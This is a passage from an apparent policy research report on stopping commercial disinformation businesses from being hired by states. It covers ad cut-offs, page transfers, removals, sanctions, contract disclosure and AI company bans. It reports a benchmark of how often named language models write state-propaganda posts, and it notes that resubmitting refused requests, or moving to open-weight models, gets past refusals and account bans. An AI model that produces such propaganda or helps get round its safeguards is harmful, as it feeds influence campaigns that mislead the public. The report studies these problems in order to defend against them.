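A website that loses one advertising company can also turn to many others. *Who Funds Misinformation?* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2023) found that fake news sites had direct contracts with 27 advertising systems on average. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Google stopped serving advertisements on the websites of Sputnik, the Russian state outlet. *Despite promises, Google and other ad platforms are still funding Russian disinformation* (Skibinski, 2022) reported that the Russian company Yandex had replaced Google within two weeks of the invasion. AdNow's advertisements also kept appearing after IAB Europe revoked the company's bidding rights.

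Cutting off advertising can make an operator cheaper to hire, because he has less income to lose. If the 340 Facebook pages run largely from Vietnam earned half as much, the illustrative price of $131,000 a year would also halve. Demonetisation is therefore most useful while a network is small and its owner may still give up, and riskiest when it leaves an owner with millions of followers and no income. None of the cases includes an owner who turned to a state after losing his advertisers, so this is only a guess based on his incentives.

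Cutting off platform payments looks more promising. Only Meta pays for popular Facebook posts, so an owner who loses the payments has to lead readers to a website and sell advertising there, as the Vietnamese operators do. Payments could also be cut early, while the operator is still working for clicks. Meta has hardly tried this, given that it invited accounts with as many as 464 fact-checks into its payment scheme. A platform that pays people can also find out who they are, which is how X connected 31 accounts to one man in Pakistan. In September 2026, according to Newsroom America, the American group Check My Ads and other organisations began pressing platforms to verify advertisers as well.

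### New accounts and transferred pages

Every network starts with accounts, so checks at registration come early enough to stop one, but blocked accounts are easy to replace. Phone codes and finished accounts cost a few cents, and many vendors sell them. In an experiment more than ten years ago, researchers bought about 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers and wrote software to recognise others made in the same way. Twitter then suspended millions. Immediately afterwards, 90% of the accounts the researchers newly bought were already suspended when delivered, but two weeks later the share had fallen to 50%. Facebook's checks have had more lasting effects. GoLaxy complained in its internal papers that it struggled to create personas there, although AI agents opened Facebook accounts in 2026, which suggests that this advantage is shrinking.

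An established page is much harder to replace than a new account because its followers can't move with the owner to another platform, and winning new ones takes months. If a state buys the page, the sale itself turns a commercial operation into part of a state campaign. A rule on transfers would therefore pass all three tests, at least in theory. When a page changes its name, subject and managers' country at about the same time, the platform could stop recommending its posts for some months and ask followers whether they want to stay. Under such a rule, "Farmtown5", which became "Kenya Watchtower" and praised Russia, would have lost most of what made it worth buying.

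No platform is known to have tried a transfer rule, so its effect can only be inferred. Facebook already shows a page's earlier names, which helps investigators but evidently doesn't put off buyers. The rule would be easy to evade in some cases. A seller can hand over the password and leave the name and the listed managers unchanged, and an owner who publishes a client's posts on his own pages transfers nothing. Most of the documented state clients hired someone rather than buying pages, so the rule would miss them.

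### Removing pages, domains and servers

Platforms use removal more than any other measure, and it usually comes late. During Canada's 2025 election, Meta took down only about half of the fraudulent pages that *The sources and response to scams using AI and fake news websites* (Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues, 2025) had identified, and the content often soon returned. In Australia, according to AFP, a new page called "AU News Today" began publishing similar political stories in mid-February 2026, before Meta removed the 13 older pages in March.

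DFRLab saw the same pattern on YouTube, where some of the AI news channels became unavailable during the research while others with identical signs of AI production appeared. At the end, 23 of the 26 channels it analysed were still active. That count probably understates what YouTube could do, because one channel had more than a million of the network's nearly two million subscribers. If YouTube had removed it, the operator would have lost over half of them. A new channel takes only a few hours of AI work to make, but it starts without an audience.

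Audience size also explains why removals hurt state networks less than commercial ones. WQCS (2023), a Florida radio station, reported that by August 2023 Meta had taken down more than 8,600 accounts, pages and groups belonging to Spamouflage, the pro-China network, after several earlier rounds of removals. Spamouflage reached mainly fake followers, which its operators could buy again, whereas a clickbait owner who loses 11,000 real readers loses a month's wages or more.

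Domains are a poor place to cut the path because they are easy to replace, as the spam study would predict. Moldova24, an online television station with links to Russian state media, ran at least 16 copies of its site, according to DFRLab's *Unveiling the Russian infrastructure supporting the Moldova24 TV channel* (2025). If a provider blocks one, viewers can use another.

Hosting is similar, since an operator who loses one host can rent from another. Sanctions don't necessarily stop a host from working either. The United States sanctioned the hosting company Aeza in July 2025. That September, the day before Moldova's parliamentary election, a portal that listed pro-European politicians as traitors went online. DFRLab's *Moldovan ‘Traitors’ portal linked to Russian cybercrime group* (2025) connects the portal's internet addresses with Aeza.

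### Bans by AI companies

An AI company can obstruct an operation by training its model to refuse certain requests and by closing the accounts of customers who misuse it. The best evidence on refusals comes from *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026). To refresh the test each week, their software collects about a million items from outlets linked to Russia, China and Iran, picks out the claims that would do most harm if people believed them, and samples 50. Each model then gets four requests for a social media post about each claim, ranging from a plain request to one that casts the model as a news influencer or campaigner. None includes the source of the claim.

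A second model judges each post and counts it as compliance if it repeats the claim or makes it worse, for example by adding invented details. It agreed with human raters 92% of the time. To find out whether a model was refusing propaganda or all political writing, the researchers also asked for posts about harmless facts, such as the Paris Olympics, and about well-documented facts that embarrass China, such as the killings around Tiananmen Square. The table shows the percentage of requests with which selected models complied.

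| Model | State-backed claims | Harmless political facts | Facts critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 70 | 55 |
| Kimi K3 | 25 | 88 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 95 | 77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | 91 | 86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67 | 96 | 18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78 | 97 | 97 |
| Ministral 14B | 91 | 96 | 98 |

The models that refuse most belong to companies that run them on their own computers, but anyone can download Llama, Gemma and Ministral. The 3-billion-parameter version of Ministral complied 88% of the time, so an operator doesn't need an expensive machine. Asking plainly for a post worked more often than any disguised request. The researchers tested only in English and expect models to comply more often in other languages. They measured how often models agreed to write the posts, but didn't test whether anyone would believe them.

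Even the strictest model is a weak barrier by itself. At 9% compliance, a program that resubmitted refused requests would need about eleven attempts per post on average if the attempts were independent, and those attempts would cost almost nothing. Many campaigns also want material that no model should refuse. The persona service that ran on Claude mostly published moderate opinions, and the operators behind the Peruvian school events used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors.

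Closing accounts works better because the company can review all of a customer's requests. It may find a campaign before anyone has bought it, as OpenAI did when a user linked to Rybar drafted proposals for election interference in Africa. Usually, though, the ban comes after the business has become part of a state campaign. The persona service already had clients when Anthropic stopped it, and the people behind A2Z continued after OpenAI banned them.

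Dougan's case is the best measure of the delay, since he replaced Western AI systems with an open-weight model on his own server in only a few months. The switch probably also lowered quality, because he later complained about the models available to him. Open-weight models have improved much since then, so an operator who loses his account today would lose less.

### Sanctions, and outlets that came back

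The EU banned RT and Sputnik in March 2022, and internet providers were supposed to block their sites. ISD's *Holding the line* reports that when analysts tested 58 domains of sanctioned Russian entities on the three largest providers in each of six EU countries, the providers blocked less than a quarter of the attempts. The German Marshall Fund's *Catch Me If EU Can* describes how RT's German channel mocked the blocking with a Soviet cartoon. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the two outlets' sites no longer appeared in Google search and their social media accounts were closed to users in the EU, although direct links to some of the websites still worked. RT and Sputnik also publish through copies of their sites and substitute accounts.

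Czech law allows fines of up to 50 million korunas ($2.38 million) and prison terms of up to eight years for distributing sanctioned content. The investigative outlet Voxpot nevertheless counted 20,975 pieces of propaganda on Czech sites, more than 7,000 of them from Sputnik, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet.

When the ban came, Sputnik's Czech edition sent its readers to a new Telegram channel, neČT24, and the channel's sister website, 42TČen, followed. DFRLab's *How Sputnik Czechia’s successor adapted to circumvent sanctions* (2026) reports that the .cz domain registry blocked the site in August 2023 because its owner had not supplied enough information. The registered owner was "Jiří Novák", whom reporters could not find at the address given. The site moved to a .com address, registered in Serbia and hosted in Bulgaria, with American name servers, so that no single country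 could easily shut it down.

Before January 2024, the site republished Russian articles, at about 225 stories a month. After that it published fewer than 30 a month, mostly interviews with Czech and Slovak politicians and commentators who sympathise with Moscow. Only ten of the 777 articles published since the change cited Russian sources. DFRLab thinks the change may have been meant to frustrate the authorities, though a shortage of money or staff would also explain the drop in output.

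The block had an effect, but the outlet it produced is harder to act against. The site has run 154 stories with representatives of Freedom and Direct Democracy, a far-right party that joined the governing coalition in November 2025 and whose leader is speaker of the lower house. Closing it now would shut down an outlet where members of the government give interviews. neČT24 has 33,000 subscribers, and DFRLab found no fake accounts working together to promote it, which suggests most of its readers are real.

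Moldova's security service closed the pro-Russian news site Gagauznews in 2022, but its Telegram channel kept running. An association led by the politician Victor Petrov, whom the EU sanctioned in 2024, manages the outlet. *Shor's Echo*, a report by the campaign group Alliance4Europe, interprets the EU ban on giving sanctioned people "economic resources" as requiring platforms to drop Gagauznews. Meta and TikTok removed Gagauznews accounts after the report, but the outlet returned as Media Pulse Moldova.

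DFRLab's *Gagauznews rebrands to launder sanctioned content into Moldova* (2026) explains how analysts recognised Gagauznews under its new name. The new Facebook page followed the old editor-in-chief, the two brands' feeds were nearly identical, and in January 2026 somebody posted a comparison of both brands' private audience figures on TikTok. The TikTok channel dated from 2022 and had changed its name, but nobody had archived it under the old one. The network had about 28,000 followers and 16.3 million views, but DFRLab does not compare this with its audience before the ban, so it is unknown whether the rebrand lost it any audience.

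Sanctions on people work differently, by deterring those who have something to lose. American sanctions would ruin a Hanoi company that lives on payments from American advertising systems, so it would have to charge a state client for that risk. Dougan had already lost his country and stood to lose very little. The Social Design Agency's planning documents run to April 2026, long after the United States sanctioned its founder. American sanctions did not affect the agency's income, which came from Moscow.

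A sanctioned client can also hire people who are not under sanctions. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Russian actor linked to new media outlet targeting Moldova* (2025) cites Reset Tech's finding that accounts in Africa, apparently for hire, promoted the outlet REST. Sanctions probably help most with suppliers who care about their reputation. A listing would have taken away the excuses of both Hetzner, which said its customer was not on a sanctions list, and Joseph Hofmann of Aurologic, who wanted to wait for the authorities.

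### Publishing government contracts

When a state hires a firm, the contract turns the commercial operation into a state campaign. A duty to publish such contracts passes the tests of supply and replacement better than anything a platform can do, because the buyer can't become a different government. But the government that would have to publish is often the one with something to hide. Publication also may not stop a purchase. Changchun published its contract with Baitao, including the fake newspapers, and the purchase still went ahead. Nobody in the city seems to have minded. China's security agencies usually don't publish their contracts.

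Requiring governments to publish their contracts would do more where journalists and opposition parties can use the information. If Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had been required to list its $2 million campaign with STOIC, it would have had to describe the work, lie about it or forgo the campaign. A national security exemption would probably have let the ministry avoid listing it.

The target country can also require agencies to declare foreign-government clients. Such a law in the Philippines would have applied to InfinitUs, a Manila company, before the first post. If an agency broke the law, prosecutors would need to prove only the undeclared contract, which is easier than proving that a Facebook comment belongs to an influence operation. The public learned of the embassy's payments from a senator and leaked files, years after the accounts had gone online.

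### Two laws on AI content and platforms

Two recent laws are relevant to these businesses, though neither is aimed at conversion. The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks their services create, including risks to elections and public debate. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable measures against those risks. Neither article makes a particular false video illegal. DFRLab suggests that undisclosed AI news on the scale of the 26 YouTube channels could fall under both. A regulator could also ask whether a platform has considered the trade in established pages, as a way to get a transfer rule without a new law.

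The act also helps outsiders report illegal material. The Lithuanian group Debunk.org used it against scam advertising on Meta's platforms, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports the removal of 91,610 advertisements and 3,799 pages for fraudulent investment schemes alone. Debunk.org stressed that it had left out lawful political speech, and misleading posts about asylum seekers often fall into that category.

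Vietnam's law of March 2026 requires clear labels on AI-generated content. It covers developers, providers and users, including foreign organisations that operate in the country, AFP reports. BeeUp seems to fall under it. Eight months after the law took effect, fact-checkers exposed the company's Belgian and Dutch pages, which suggests the law had not shut the business down. A label might reduce an operator's clicks, but it doesn't show who paid for a post, so it does little to stop a commercial operation from being turned to a state campaign.

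### Costs to lawful publishers

A chokepoint is effective because few companies offer the service, but this also makes it dangerous, since a publisher who is cut off has nowhere else to go, whether or not he did anything wrong. Card companies cut off WikiLeaks, saying it was breaking the law or encouraging others to do so. Boise State Public Radio (2013) quotes an activist, Reitman, who saw a trend towards silencing controversial sites through their payment providers, the "weakest link". A campaigner on the other side answered that card companies may choose their customers and that he was only asking them to follow their own policies.

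The campaign against counterfeit software shows how governments can use that freedom of choice. In *Internet Payment Blockades* (2015), Bridy explains that American rights holders had failed to get a law or a court ruling that would make card companies police the internet for them. The executive branch then secured the companies' agreement informally. This worked quickly and reached sellers far beyond American jurisdiction, but neither Congress nor a judge had decided who should be cut off. *Revenue Chokepoints*, a book chapter on similar programmes, raises the possibility that they hit lawful sites by accident or, worse, on purpose. Counterfeits are at least easy to define, whereas the lists of unreliable news sites that researchers use come from private raters. An advertising company that treated such a list as binding would give those raters a great deal of power.

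Mistakes are likely because companies act on suspicion and rarely explain their decisions. Revolut closed the accounts of Ovik Mkrtchyan's company after the London Post published a false article about him. A smear can therefore get its target cut off by measures meant for people who publish smears.

Governments can also abuse these powers deliberately. Vietnam's Force 47 already campaigns to get Facebook to suspend the pages of government critics. A Czech government that included the far right would inherit any power its predecessor had created to close 42TČen, and might use it against a different target. A model's refusals can also serve a government. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote posts about harmless facts 96% of the time, but wrote posts about facts unwelcome to Beijing only 18% of the time.

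Some measures carry less of this risk because nobody has to judge an opinion. The Czech registry acted on missing owner details. A transfer rule would be based on a page's name and managers, and a disclosure law on a contract. These measures can still harm legitimate publishers. Clubs merge, local papers change hands, and exiled journalists have good reasons not to give a registry their address. Publishers therefore need to be told the reason for any action against them, and they need a quick appeal and perhaps a confidential way to prove their identity.

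### The cases against the chokepoints

The judgement on each case in the table is based on what happened to the operator or to similar operators. The transfer and disclosure rules are untested. Where no state client is known, the judgement is about what would have happened if one had appeared.

| Case | Would probably have stopped or delayed conversion | Would have affected only the later campaign |
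|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese and Sri Lankan pages; YouTube channels (no state client found) | A transfer rule, if a state bought them; early loss of platform payments might have kept them small | Removal of the largest pages and channels |
| "Farmtown5", later "Kenya Watchtower" | A transfer rule | Removal of the page; closing the writer's ChatGPT account |
| AdNow in Romania (no state order found) | Nothing identified, since its founder's political ties are older than the company | Exclusion from advertising exchanges, if they also blocked undeclared servers |
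| InfinitUs | A Philippine duty to declare foreign-government clients | Removal of its fake accounts |
| Social Design Agency | Nothing, since its client was its own government | Loss of hosting and domains, for days or weeks; sanctions on suppliers |
| Dougan | Nothing identified, since he depended on Moscow for money and a passport | AI bans, which delayed him by a few months |
| GoLaxy | Nothing, since a state institute created it | Facebook's account checks, which slowed its work there |
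| Haimai and Baitao | Nothing, since Changchun published its contract and still paid | Removal from Google News, with little effect on sales |
| STOIC | Publication of ministry contracts, without a security exemption | Bans by OpenAI and Meta |
| Persona service on Claude (clients unknown) | A duty to declare clients, if the operator obeyed it | Anthropic's ban, until the operator moved to an open-weight model |
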